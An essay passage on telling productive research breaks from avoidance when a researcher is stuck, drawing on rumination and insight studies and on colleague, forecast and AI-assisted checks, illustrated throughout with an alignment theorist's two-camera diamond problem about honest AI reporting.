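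Some thoughts belong in two rows. "The induction on page 14 fails, and I'm an idiot" contains a claim about the proof and a judgement of herself, and she can check only the claim. She should write the claim down, even if it came to her during a bad night.

Occupational psychologists make similar distinctions in studying how people think about work in their free time. *Too Committed to Switch Off* lists five kinds that researchers commonly measure, including affective rumination (brooding about work), problem-solving pondering, and psychological detachment (not thinking about work at all). In surveys, employees who ponder problems in their free time tend to be more creative at work, while those who brood are less creative or no different. These findings are mostly correlations, and the creativity may partly explain the thoughts, since there is some evidence that people brood less after their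 creative work has gone well. None of the five kinds separates new ideas from old ones, so a theorist who spent all evening on her fifth camera would count as pondering.

Brooding can also feel like work. *The role of perceived autonomy support and fear of failure*, a diary study, describes it as recurrent thinking that often doesn't solve the problem, and says that people who ruminate believe it is useful. A theorist might spend an hour going over why she failed and feel that she has been facing up to the research problem, but if she can't write down anything about that problem afterwards, she has only been thinking about herself.

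Some worry is normal after getting stuck. Derks, van Mierlo and Kühner (2025), in *Unfinished Tasks and Unsettled Minds*, followed 86 employees for a working week. On days when people got less done than usual, they were more frustrated, and this frustration statistically explained why they thought about work more in the evening. People answered all the questions in a single evening survey, so a bad mood may have affected every answer. Still, a theorist at an impasse has got little done almost by definition, so she could infer very little from a gloomy evening about whether she was right to stop.

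Worry is also a less informative sign in someone who always worries. *Antecedents, outcomes and measurement of work related-cognition in non-work time* reports that more neurotic people, who are prone to worry and negative emotion, brood more about work even after accounting for how stressful their jobs are. It is therefore more useful to compare a researcher's worry during a break with how she usually feels when she is away from a problem.

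### Dread, restlessness and hopelessness

A break can also turn into anxious drift, in which a person neither works on the problem nor rests from it. Researchers who describe this from experience mention dread of reopening their notes, restless switching between activities, and general hopelessness.

Dread is the most specific of these, because it concerns a particular file or page. Often she dreads what the page might reveal about her more than the mathematics, as Matuschak did when he feared finding out that he was incompetent. Some reluctance is compatible with a good break, since Poincaré was disgusted with his arithmetic when he left for the seaside. Dread that grows between Monday and Wednesday is more worrying, because it will make her Thursday appointment harder to keep.

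Restlessness is harder to interpret. One writer on the LessWrong forum describes bouncing between activities without getting much value from any of them. The writer says other useful work can be a reasonable way to mull over a hard problem, and becomes concerned only when the alternatives are doomscrolling or tasks that clearly aren't worth doing. The writer suggests accepting that the easy approaches probably won't work and preparing for some hours of concentrated effort.

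Another participant objects that this suits only some people, and that others do better to step back and ask whether they could approach the problem in a way they would enjoy, or whether they would rather work on something else. The objection is fair, but both responses require her to stop hopping and make a decision. An alignment theorist may find this especially hard because so much online seems relevant. An evening of anxiously reading forecasts about when dangerous AI will arrive can feel like part of the job, although it doesn't advance her work on the two cameras.

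Hopelessness can be useful. One LessWrong commenter treats a general feeling of hopelessness as a sign of a mistaken assumption and looks for that assumption. The commenter usually ends up feeling hopeless about only one path, with a better idea of what to do next. For the theorist, "I'll never solve this" might become "I'll never solve this with a model in which the diamond and the hack are interchangeable", which is true and lets her see what to change.

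This works only if the feeling comes from the problem. A tired person can feel hopeless about a good approach, and may find a "mistaken assumption" in it because she is looking for one.

### Signs that also fit tiredness or illness

Weiher, Varol and Horz (2022), in *Being Tired or Having Much Left Undone*, asked 74 new teachers to fill in a diary three times a day for five days, including a weekend. Teachers brooded more on evenings after they had left more tasks unfinished or had been more tired, and each factor predicted brooding separately. A theorist who broods about her proof in the evening may therefore be reacting to the proof, to a bad night's sleep or to both. Brooding didn't predict how energetic teachers felt the next morning, so one bad evening needn't spoil the rest of the break.

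Tiredness often brings low mood and poor concentration, which can easily look like hopelessness and restlessness. Dread of one particular page is less typical of tiredness, so it helps to check whether the trouble is confined to the problem. If she is happily working on another proof and feels sick only when she thinks of this one, tiredness is an unlikely explanation. If cooking, friends and easy mathematics have all become an effort, she should probably rest before drawing any conclusions about the diamond.

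The distinction isn't always clear. Weiher and colleagues describe a theory in which fatigue is an emotion that steers people away from unrewarding effort and toward something more rewarding. If that is right, a theorist who has failed to prove the same lemma for a month may really feel tired whenever she thinks about it but fine as soon as she opens her email, and more sleep might not help much.

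Illness can produce the same signs. Researchers have often linked rumination to depression. Hopelessness that lasts for weeks and spreads well beyond work is a reason to see a doctor. Treating that hopelessness as information about a theorem, or responding to it with a day of concentrated effort, would be a mistake.

### When nothing comes to mind

A researcher may also go for days without thinking about the problem and then come back with something useful. Poincaré had forgotten his mathematics during the excursion, and his idea came as he stepped onto the omnibus. The physicists and writers in the diary studies were, by definition, thinking about something else just before each mind-wandering idea. If breaks work through forgetting or a fresh look, it is normal not to think about the problem during one.

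Not thinking about the problem during a break has other advantages. *Too Committed to Switch Off* notes that reviews have consistently linked detachment from work with better health and well-being. If she made a definite plan before leaving, Masicampo and Baumeister's results also suggest that she should expect the problem not to intrude on her thoughts, and that its absence may even mean she intends to keep the plan.

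But someone with an ugh field would also experience silence, since her thoughts turn away before they reach the problem. The two may feel identical until something reminds her of the proof, when the difference is more likely to show. Suppose a colleague asks on Tuesday how the diamond is going. If she can say what the open question is, finds it mildly interesting and still means to look at it on Thursday, she can go back to her gardening. If she changes the subject and starts thinking of reasons why Thursday won't work, she has probably spent the past two days at least partly avoiding the problem.

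Nobody has tested whether wincing at a reminder of the work distinguishes avoidance from incubation, and a wince can come from embarrassment at having no news. It is safer to judge by whether the person still intends to follow the plan after the reminder. Someone who is calm only because she has quietly dropped the plan is already drifting.

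## After the break: whether the problem now looks different

On Thursday, the theorist returns from the break with one thought, that someone has to act to hack a camera, while a diamond can just sit there. Coming back with an idea is weak evidence that the break helped. She may have rejected the same idea last week and forgotten, or it may feel right and be wrong. A change in how she states the problem is better evidence, because it should let her do something she couldn't do on Monday, and she can often check that within an hour.

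She tries the thought on the model with the single shared hack. Once she adds actions to the model, she can no longer swap the diamond (d) and the hack (h), because only the hack needs an action. Then she imagines a guard who puts the diamond out every morning. Now the diamond needs an action too, so the swap works again.

So her first answer fails, but she knows why, and her question is now narrower. In her note, she asked what is true of a diamond but not of a hack. She can now ask how putting out a diamond differs from hacking a camera.

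This gives her a reason to spend Thursday on the problem, but it doesn't show that the break caused the change. She might have had the same thought at her desk on Monday afternoon.

### How an impasse ends

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson developed representational change theory, the main theory of why a new framing helps. As *Intuition and Insight* explains it, people's existing knowledge can constrain how they see a problem. When they run out of moves within those constraints, they reach an impasse, which ends when they see the problem differently.

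A problem can look different after a break because the researcher has dropped an assumption. Suppose a gardener has to plant four trees so that each is the same distance from all the others. According to *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*, most people first picture flat ground, although the problem doesn't require it. The task is impossible on flat ground, but they can solve it by planting three trees in a triangle and the fourth on a hill in the middle.

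The other way is to regroup the parts of the problem, which *Search and insight processes in card sorting games* describes as breaking up familiar chunks and building new ones. In one kind of puzzle, people move a single matchstick to correct a sum in Roman numerals. They readily see that VII contains a loose stick, but they find it harder to see X as two sticks, one of which can slide to make a V, because they are used to reading X as one symbol.

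A theorist can get stuck in both ways. A theorist who adds a fifth camera is assuming that the answer lies in the sensors. Treating "the camera shows a diamond" as a single fact is more like reading X as one symbol, and writing x = d OR hx splits that fact into the diamond and the hack.

Some psychologists doubt that anything so special happens. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* describes the rival view of Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, who argued that insight problems are ordinary problems with a huge or badly defined space to search. They studied the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. People can try arrangements for hours, but none can work, because every domino covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and only 30 of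 the other. Kaplan and Simon found that more people solved the problem when its important features were easier to notice.

If they are right, a theorist doesn't have to wait for her view of the problem to change suddenly. She could list the features she has been ignoring and try each in turn. Under both theories, she needs to attend to something different, so a new framing is a good sign.

There is less evidence than one might expect that solvers' representations change. Bieth, Kenett and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in semantic memory structure support successful problem-solving and analogical transfer*, point out that researchers often infer the change from somebody finding the answer, which is circular. They tried to measure the change separately, using riddles. In one, a man asks for a glass of water in a bar, the barman points a shotgun at him, and the man says thank you and leaves.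 The answer is that he had hiccups. Before and after working on a riddle, people rated how closely related 190 pairs of words were, such as "remedy" and "fear".

After people solved a riddle, they saw words relevant to the answer as more closely related, along with words that had at first seemed only distantly related. In a second study, the result for distant words replicated well, but the result for relevant words appeared on only one of four measures. A third study compared solvers with people who had failed and been told the answer. Being told the answer strengthened the links between relevant words more, while finding it strengthened the links between distant words more, at least on one measure.

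Few people solved the riddles, and the main analysis of the first study included only 22 successful attempts. The second set of ratings also came after the answer, so we can't tell from them whether the change came first. But people whose ratings had changed in these ways were also more likely to solve a second riddle with the same structure and a different subject. A theorist could similarly check whether her new framing helps with a neighbouring problem.

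### Can you feel a solution coming?

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked people how close they felt to an answer while they worked. In the first experiment, volunteers tried five insight problems and five puzzles that people solve in steps, such as measuring out 77 ounces of water with four containers. Every 15 seconds they marked a line running from "cold" to "hot". The second experiment replaced the puzzles with algebra. After excluding people who solved too few problems or solved them too quickly, the researchers had warmth ratings from 19 people in the first experiment and 39 in the second.

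People's sense of warmth, or closeness to a solution, rose gradually when they did algebra but hardly rose before they solved an insight problem, even 15 seconds before the answer. The difference was modest, at 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, on a scale where 0 means no difference between the two kinds of problem and 1 means warmth always rose more steadily on the routine ones. Researchers who later used magic tricks found no difference in warmth between solutions that people said came by insight and other solutions.

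Before they started, people in the second experiment also predicted how they would do. They were fairly good at ranking the algebra problems by how likely they were to solve them (a correlation of 0.40 with their results), but their rankings of the insight problems barely predicted their results (0.08). They expected to solve 59% of the insight problems and solved 34%. For algebra, they expected 73% and solved 55%. The number of other people who solved an insight problem predicted much better whether a given person would solve it (0.77). An unsolved problem has no record of how many people solved it, but a theorist can at least ask how long other capable people have been stuck on it.

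A steady feeling of getting closer may even be a bad sign. *What about False Insights?* (Danek and Wiley, 2017) summarises an earlier experiment by Metcalfe in which warmth jumped suddenly before 76% of correct solutions to insight problems and 52% of incorrect ones. If right and wrong answers were equally common, about 59% of answers that followed a sudden jump would be right, but only about a third of those that followed a gradual rise. Metcalfe's subjects may have gradually talked themselves into their wrong answers.

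A proof takes both calculation and insight. A theorist halfway through a long calculation can probably trust her sense of how much is left. But if she is waiting for a new way to see the two cameras, how close she feels to an answer on Thursday morning may not match how close she is.

### When the "aha" is wrong

Sudden answers often come with a rush of certainty and pleasure. This "aha" feeling is some evidence that an answer is right, though wrong answers often come with it too. *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight* reviews studies with word puzzles, anagrams and magic tricks in which solutions that came with insight tended to be more accurate than those that came without it.

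Danek and Wiley showed 70 students short films of magic tricks and asked how each was done. The students rated the strength of any "aha" from 0 to 100 and never learned whether they were right. Ratings averaged 66.5 for correct solutions and 52.3 for incorrect ones. But 417 of the 1,124 incorrect solutions (37%) had ratings above the average for correct ones.

There were only 654 correct solutions. If about half of them were also above their own average, then roughly 56% of the strongest "aha" feelings came with wrong answers. Wrong answers were so common partly because the researchers had told the students to offer ideas they weren't sure of. Most of a theorist's ideas at an impasse will also be wrong, so an "aha" can be more likely with a correct idea than with a wrong one and still accompany wrong ideas more often than not.

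In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) produced false insights on purpose. Students read a list of words such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solved anagrams. Some of the anagrams were tricks, such as one that looked like a scrambled "gardener" but was really "endanger". The students had an "aha" with a wrong answer on 37% of the trick anagrams, compared with 7% to 9% of the others. They rated the false insights only slightly weaker than the true ones (5.8 compared with 6.1 out of 10).

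A second experiment tested which part of the trick mattered. People had false insights on 24% of the trick anagrams with both the related list and the misleading arrangement of letters, 12% with only the list, 7% with only the arrangement, and 9% with neither. Similarly, a theorist who spends her break reading about causal models might come back to find that her problem looks just like one. The resemblance may be real, but she would probably have felt it even if it weren't.

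A feeling of insight can also make unrelated claims seem truer. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, showed people statements such as "people's core qualities are fixed" along with an anagram. People who solved the anagram with an "aha" rated the statement as truer, but only when the two were presented together. A theorist who suddenly sees how to prove a small lemma might therefore feel surer of the theorem it was meant for, even if the lemma does little to support it.

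She may also check the idea less honestly. In *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, people compared their own answers with the correct ones and sometimes marked a wrong answer as right. Their "aha" ratings averaged 3.29 for those answers and 2.44 for wrong answers they admitted. They may have refused to give up an answer because it felt good, or the feeling may have made them careless. In either case, it would help to write down what would count against an idea before testing it.

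In diary studies of physicists and writers, "aha" ideas lost most of their extra importance within months. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes one of those studies by profession. Over six months, writers' ratings of how creative their "aha" ideas were fell from 5.07 to 4.59 out of 7, while physicists' ratings rose from 3.98 to 4.45. That gives theorists some reassurance, but physicists' ratings of their other ideas rose at least as much, so the "aha" feeling didn't predict which ideas would improve. The participants were also rating their own ideas, and a creative idea in physics can be false.

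Even when the answer is correct, an "aha" doesn't show that the problem has been reframed. In *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, Wiley and Miller (2026) gave 377 students four puzzles that usually mislead people at first, including the matchstick sums. Each student reported the first move they considered, then gave an answer and an "aha" rating. Ratings were highest among students whose first move was already right. If the feeling marked a changed representation, they should have been highest among students who started wrong and ended with the correct answer. On the two matchstick puzzles, students who recovered from a wrong start reported no more "aha" than students who never found the answer.

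Wiley and Miller acknowledge that some students may have changed how they saw the puzzle before they wrote down a first move. They think people report an "aha" because an answer came easily or because they are pleased to have one. If so, a theorist's most valuable hour after a break might bring little feeling of insight.

### Reframing or rewording?

A theorist needs a way to recognise a real reframing without relying on how it feels. It should do at least one of three things: decide an open case, rule out an approach for a reason she can state, or give her a question she can work on today. Colouring the chessboard does the first two, because it settles whether the dominoes fit and explains why trying more arrangements is pointless.

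Rewording does none of these. Suppose she changes "How do we get the AI to report honestly?" into "How do we align the AI's answers with its beliefs?" The second version sounds more technical, but it doesn't let her answer anything she couldn't answer before. People can produce rewordings like this indefinitely, whether they are avoiding the problem or working hard on it.

Nobody has validated these tests, which apply whether or not the two versions are logically equivalent. In the puzzle of the three mislabelled boxes, putting the labels first changed only the wording, but it helped many people see a move they had been missing. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* points out another use for equivalent versions. "a AND b" means the same as "NOT (NOT a OR NOT b)", so a theorist who wants different things to happen in the two cases has found a mistake in her own thinking.

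She should also check that she is still working on the same problem. Xu's essay quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on how mathematicians solve a major problem. After years of partial results, they state a conjecture that covers all the cases they know, then check whether it would imply the original problem. If it does, they have made a major reduction. If they skip this check, they may spend another year on a conjecture that wouldn't help.

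A framing that fails the tests on Thursday could still turn out well, as Darwin's insight about breeders did after settling little for a long time. But until a framing passes, the theorist has no more evidence than she had on Monday.

### The camera problem, before and after

Xu's example of the two cameras shows how reframing a vague question can make it decidable. A theorist might begin by asking what it means for an AI to report honestly on whether the diamond is there. She could discuss honesty, belief and meaning for weeks without settling anything.

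Now each camera has its own hack, so x = d OR hx and y = d OR hy. The AI's internal model contains these variables, and a reporting method is a rule for turning them into a yes or a no. Xu compares three rules. The first outputs d. The second outputs x AND y, which is yes when both cameras show a diamond. The third outputs d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy, which is yes only if the diamond is there and nobody has hacked either camera. The vague question becomes a choice among these rules, and the theorist can work through every possible situation.

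| Situation | d | x AND y | d AND NOT hx AND NOT hy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, no hack | yes | yes | yes |
| Diamond there, at least one camera hacked | yes | yes | no |
| Diamond gone, at most one camera hacked | no | no | no |
| Diamond gone, both cameras hacked | no | yes | no |

The rule "x AND y" fails only in the last row, where it indicates a diamond that isn't there. A person watching both screens would make the same mistake, so the rule only matches what people would have believed anyway. That is a stated reason for rejecting the rule, and the same objection applies to any method that merely predicts what people will conclude from the cameras.

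The third rule never reports a missing diamond as present. Its errors are all in the second row, where the diamond is safe but someone has tampered with a camera. Xu asks whether this rule is acceptable too and leaves the question open. The answer depends on what people want to know. The rule is sometimes wrong if the question is "is the diamond there?" but always right if the question is "is the diamond there, and can I trust both cameras?" The theorist began by asking what honesty means. She can now ask what an AI should say when the diamond is safe but a camera has been hacked, and she could settle that in a few hours.

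The table also shows that she can't choose a rule by how often it is right. Suppose, for illustration, that the diamond is there on 99% of days and each camera is hacked on 1% of days, all independently. (Real thieves would be more likely to hack the cameras on the day of the theft.) Then "x AND y" is wrong about once in a million days, while the cautious third rule is wrong about once in fifty. Average accuracy therefore strongly favors "x AND y", even though it would miss a well-planned theft that the third rule would catch.

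Each small change to the model gives her another case to decide. Xu adds obstructions, for example, so that x = (d AND NOT ox) OR hx, where ox means that something is blocking camera x. Now "x AND y" can also be false when the diamond is safe behind a cardboard box, so it can be wrong whether or not the diamond is there. Even the dead end with the single shared hack counts as progress by the same tests, because it rules out every method that uses only that model, so she knows to look for what the model leaves out.

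Xu describes a similar change in the early work on eliciting latent knowledge. The researchers had been asking what they would want if an AI modelled the world as a low-level physics simulation, or as logical sentences and rules of inference. Then they worked out an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Xu calls this a small breakthrough. It gave them an extremely precise idea of what they wanted to happen in at least one case, which they could test proposals against, though it didn't give them an algorithm.

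### Notation and missing skills

The symbols alone probably don't explain the progress in the camera example. In *How I do research*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner warns that people who formalise their thoughts too early get "useless mathy sludge", and that having mathematics for an idea doesn't mean they have made progress. He wants to understand the problem well enough that the right equation seems obvious.

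This seems to conflict with Xu, who advises being as specific as possible and suggests writing a case out as an explicit logical circuit. In Xu's view, vague thinking often hides structure that an algorithm would need. But Xu formalises small cases to find out what he wants, whereas Turner is mainly worried about people who formalise a general idea they don't yet understand. If the theorist wrote "let H be the honesty function" and proved three things about H, she still wouldn't know what the AI should say about a hacked camera. The much simpler formula x = d OR hx answers that question for one of the three rules.

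Turner also warns against getting stuck with patches. When a proposed solution breaks, he tries to understand deeply why it broke, and if the problem is badly defined, he restates it. The theorist could patch her idea about actions by adding that putting out a diamond doesn't count as an action. That would deal with the guard, but only because she had told the model which action was which, and telling them apart was the problem she set out to solve.

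Sometimes a researcher comes back from a break with the same confusion as before. Turner thinks researchers rarely lack the basic skills to start on a problem, but that those who do will probably notice, because their thoughts keep returning to the same kind of confusion about a formalism. He advises finding whatever would clear it up, by asking someone if necessary, and then getting back to work.

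Lacking a skill can look like fixation, but a longer break won't fix it. When she is fixated, she keeps trying the same approach, but when she lacks a skill, she may try several and get lost at the same point in each. Suppose she has tried adding time, then actions, then a third camera, and each time she can't work out whether learning about the hack should change what she believes about the diamond. She probably needs to learn about conditional independence, which describes when, once you know one fact, learning a second shouldn't change what you believe about a third. She can stop reading once she can do a small exercise that she can't do now.

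## Checks made alone, with colleagues and with AI systems

A theorist who has been away from a proof for two weeks is not a very reliable judge of whether she is avoiding it, because she has a stake in the answer. If she decides that she is incubating the proof, she can go on gardening with a clear conscience instead of opening her notes. Some people are biased the other way. *in defence of procrastination* argues that academics are told so often that they should always be writing that ordinary rest feels like failure, and someone who has absorbed this message may call every break avoidance.

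She can't rely on looking back either, because the outcome of a break affects how she remembers it. Suppose two theorists each spend three uneasy weeks away from a proof, and only one has an idea on the last day. A year later, that theorist will probably remember three weeks of incubation and the other three weeks of wasted time, although the weeks were much the same. This is a form of hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as leading naturally to whatever happened next.

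The same essay proposes a better question, "What is this pause doing, and when does it stop being useful?" An answer like "It's letting the camera idea fade, and it stops on Thursday" is more informative than "I'm incubating" because it can more easily turn out to be false. But she is still the one answering, so it helps to have a record she can't adjust afterwards, or another person to ask.

### A prediction written before the break

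The note she leaves with the problem already names the obstacle and a return time. She can add two forecasts, such as a 90% chance that she will be at her desk on Thursday at ten and a 30% chance that she will come back with something new to try. On Thursday she reads the forecasts before anything else and writes down what happened.

This stops her from deciding later that she never meant to come back on Thursday, or that she had expected the idea. It also shows fairly quickly whether she keeps her appointments. If she was 90% sure before each of twelve breaks that she would come back on time, and did so after only five, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. If her 90% forecasts were accurate, a record this poor would have about 1 chance in 20,000. The next time she feels 90% sure, 40% would be a better forecast.

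The forecasts don't show whether a break did any good. She could dread every return, come back on time anyway, and still spend the morning formatting her references. The forecasts are also easy to game. One like "I'll make some progress" can't turn out wrong, and she may stop writing forecasts before the breaks she feels uneasy about, which matter most. She would do well to count any break without a forecast as a late return.

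### Twenty-five minutes with the problem

Sometimes a researcher can't tell whether she is dreading her notes until she opens them. She can set a timer for 25 minutes, sit down with the open question and a blank page, and see what she does. Matuschak finds that intervals of about this length help when he is struggling to concentrate, and compares them to lifting lighter weights at the gym. He often needs a few minutes to settle after a break, so she should probably ignore how she works in the first five minutes.

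In the two-camera example, the open question was how putting out a diamond differs from hacking a camera. If the researcher writes "the guard needs a diamond to put out, but the hacker doesn't", she is working on that question, even if the idea turns out to be wrong. She is avoiding it if she instead checks whether a cited paper has a newer version and then answers an email.

Avoidance can be hard to notice when it looks like research. To stop himself escaping into the literature, Matuschak keeps his computer's WiFi off in the morning. To turn it on, he has to state how long he wants it for, such as three minutes. If a theorist asks for three minutes of internet four times in one 25-minute session, that is a sign that she may be avoiding the problem.

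This check can reveal dread, including an ugh field, that she couldn't notice while away from the problem, but it is less good at showing the cause. She may have stopped because she was tired, or because the question was too vague to work on. Even sleepiness is ambiguous, because Matuschak often feels sleepy when he is stuck, which he attributes to getting less stimulation than he expects. She should try again on another morning before drawing a conclusion.

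She could also pass the test without making progress, by happily spending 25 minutes on a fifth camera or on tidying her notation. To prevent this, she can decide beforehand that only a new line about the open question will count.

If breaks work through forgetting, returning after one day may revive the approach she was trying to forget. The test therefore works best at the planned end of a break, or at any time during a break with no planned end. If the session goes badly, she needn't make up for it by pushing harder. Matuschak finds it better to take only a notebook into a different room and spend the next interval writing or sketching by hand.

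### Curious or dutiful?

Matuschak regularly asks himself whether he has become dutiful about some part of his research, because he flinches less when he is curious. The difference is clear in his example of a setback, in which he is halfway through writing up an experiment and notices that one column of the data doesn't support his conclusion. If he is being dutiful, he treats the column as an obstacle to get past as fast as possible, whereas if he is curious, he wants to know what is going on and what to try next.

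For the theorist, the equivalent is the suspicious induction on page 14. She will probably reread the page if she wants to know why the induction fails, but she may not if she only wants the problem to go away. This check takes a few seconds and can warn her before she misses any appointments.

It also gives false alarms. Matuschak is rarely curious about his programming problems, which often involve tools he expects to be replaced within a year, but he still has to solve them. The last five pages of a correct proof can be just as dull, and feeling dutiful about them doesn't mean she is avoiding anything.

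The check misses people who are curious about the wrong thing, such as someone fascinated by her tenth paper about causal models. She can also give herself the answer she wants, as with any question about a feeling. Writing down three things she would like to know about the stuck problem is harder to fake. It may also make her more curious about the problem, since Matuschak says he can usually summon curiosity by asking a lot of questions.

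### Records and small experiments

Matuschak has done more than most people to replace impressions with records. For years, an app on his watch has prompted him at a few random times each day to rate his mental energy from 1 to 5. Because the times are random, he can't record only the hours when he feels particularly good or bad.

After a year, he had roughly 50 to 75 ratings for each hour of the day. His energy was highest from 8 am to 1 pm and dropped sharply at about 2 pm. He had been taking a long break at noon and returning to work just as his energy dropped. He now does his main work in one block of six or seven hours, starting between 7 and 8 am, and says he gets more done than he used to in nine or ten hours spread across the day. He also tried afternoon naps and exercise, but neither raised his energy much later in the day.

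A theorist can use a record like this to tell whether her reluctance comes from the problem or from the time of day she works on it. If she only opens her proof at three in the afternoon, her reluctance may have little to do with the proof.

She could also set her watch to prompt her to note what she is working on. Suppose she believes that she spends half her working time on the proof. Over two weeks the watch taps her 40 times, and she is working on the proof for only six of them. The true share is then probably between 7% and 29%. This is a good way to detect displacement activity, although she can get around it by counting the tenth paper as work on the proof. The taps would also miss any thinking outside working hours, for which Graham's shower test is more useful.

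Matuschak then ran an experiment on his working intervals. A common recommendation is to work for 25 minutes and rest for 5, which should leave 17% of the time for breaks. He measured the actual share at 28%, because he tended to overrun and then took a while to settle. So every morning for 40 days, he randomly chose an interval of 25, 35, 45 or 55 minutes, using each length on ten days, and rated his focus.

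He got almost an hour more working time on a typical day with 45- or 55-minute intervals, but shallow focus was about twice as likely with 55 minutes as with 25. Long intervals did no noticeable harm in the first two hours, but by the end of the block he was unfocused in half of them. He switched to using 55-minute intervals until 10 am, 45-minute intervals until noon and 25-minute intervals after that. Two months later, he was getting about 45 minutes more work into the same block and reaching high levels of focus more often.

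Choosing the length at random kept him from saving the long intervals for his good days. But ten days for each length isn't many, and he knew which length he was using when he rated his focus. He also rated his focus poorly when programming, which he says was because the work was mundane and annoying, so an unlucky mix of tasks could have distorted the comparison.

More importantly, a theorist can be focused without making progress. She could be deeply focused on her fifth camera, and neither the energy ratings nor the trial would reveal it.

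His method works best for things that happen often. He has several intervals every morning, so 40 days gave him a good deal of data. A theorist could test breaks the same way, by tossing a coin at each impasse to decide whether to stop or carry on. But the average benefit of a break is so small that, with a dozen impasses a year, she would need about thirty years to have a good chance of detecting it.

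### Telling a colleague

A colleague usually has less at stake in the answer than the researcher does. In the simplest check, the researcher states the problem as it now stands in a sentence or two, and the colleague asks what is new since they last discussed it.

In March, she might say that if one hack controls every camera, she can swap the diamond and the hack and nothing changes. In April, she might say she is trying to work out how putting out a diamond differs from hacking a camera. This question is new, and she can work on it today, which is one test of a real reframing. If she instead says she is "thinking about the ontology of the sensors", her colleague can ask what that lets her do, and she may find she has no answer.

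A dead end is also worth reporting. Some researchers say they would count a week as progress even if every option they explored turned out to be useless, because they could then rule those options out. But the theorist needs to have shown something, such as that adding actions to the model isn't enough, rather than merely felt bad about the model.

This check detects rewording and drift, since it is hard to state a problem clearly after a month without thinking about it. It can miss slow progress that she can't yet put into words. Darwin might have had nothing new to tell a colleague for most of his confused year. She can also game the check by choosing a different listener every time, because everything will be new to them. It is better to go back to the same person, or to write down the problem as she stated it and start the next conversation from there.

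Some researchers find that talking to lots of people helps most when they are stuck. One of those people may know a fact she lacks, or may ask why she is looking at cameras at all. Part of the benefit could be social. On a cynical view, the desire to impress other people motivates much research, and a listener's interest provides some of that reward before there is a result. That may be useful if it gets her to return to her notes. But by the tenth conversation, she may be enjoying having an interesting problem without working on it. She can check whether the last few conversations added anything to her notes.

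She also risks showing somebody an idea too early. If a colleague had raised the example of the guard and shrugged off her idea about actions, she might have dropped it before it led her to a narrower question.

Quick verdicts deserve less weight than people tend to give them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had AI safety researchers score research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After the discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only preferences they felt strongly confident about.

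Both the discussion and the confidence seem to have mattered. In a LessWrong thread about *TASTE*, one of its creators said that agreement stayed around chance when researchers had only weak or medium confidence, even after they had talked. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. The researchers judged proposals for experiments, not theory, and a commenter in the thread estimated that they spent only about ten minutes on each. Still, many ideas discussed over lunch get less time than that. If a colleague dislikes an idea, it is worth asking how confident they are and talking it through before dropping it.

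A supervisor is a riskier listener, because supervisors can reward some answers and not others. If every meeting begins with "what have you got?", a theorist learns to bring something, and the easiest things to bring are a literature survey, a dataset, or a lemma she can prove before the meeting. Matuschak drifted toward visible output out of fear alone, and someone whose funding depends on the meeting has a stronger reason to do so. A check meant to catch avoidance would then encourage displacement activity. The check works better when the supervisor isn't attached to the original plan and asks about the obstacle before asking for results. Otherwise, the theorist may find it very hard to admit that she can't do what they agreed.

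### Giving the stuck step to an AI system

A theorist can also ask an AI model to try the step she is stuck on. She first has to state the step precisely enough that an answer would be right or wrong, which is a useful check even if she never sends the question.

"I'm stuck on the diamond problem" isn't precise enough. Her idea about actions is easier to state. Let d mean that the diamond is there, h that someone has hacked the cameras, a that someone has taken the action a hack needs, and g that the guard has put the diamond out. Her model then says:

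- x = d OR h, and y = d OR h (each camera shows a diamond in either case);
- if h, then a;
- if d, then g.

She can ask a current model whether the variables can be relabelled so that d and h swap places and all of these statements stay true. It should answer almost immediately that they can, if a and g swap places too. This confirms her objection about the guard in a form she can check line by line.

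If she can't write the step down, she may not have reached the impasse she thought she had, but this doesn't prove avoidance. Xu's question about what structure the simplified model is missing is good, even though nobody could mark an answer right or wrong. At that stage, she can only pose smaller cases, such as the one about actions.

A successful attempt by an AI system can settle a lot. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that the model solved or made progress on 372. Solutions took about three hours' worth of computing on average. Experts had tried and failed for decades to solve many of the problems.

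One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. Another result concerned Barnette's Conjecture in graph theory. Jake Boggan, in a comment quoted by Simon Willison (2026), says he worked on it on and off for 24 years and spent thousands of hours on it. He says that the summer before, he believed for a few days that he had solved it.

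The proofs don't show whether Boggan's years of on-and-off work were incubation, avoidance or an enjoyable hobby. When a model proves a step that a theorist was stuck on, she can learn that the step was provable and may be able to move on, but she can't learn from the proof whether she was right to take a break.

A failed attempt is harder to interpret, since the model made no progress on about nine-tenths of OpenAI's problems. Suppose a theorist thinks her lemma is equally likely to be true or false. A failure should lower her confidence in the lemma more if the model would probably have proved it were it true.

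| Chance that the model would prove the lemma, if true | Her belief in the lemma after one failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

If her lemma is like the famous problems in OpenAI's collection, the top row is probably closest, and a failure means very little. If it is a small technical step that nobody else has had reason to try, the bottom row may be closer, and a failure would be a fairly good sign that the lemma is false or misstated.

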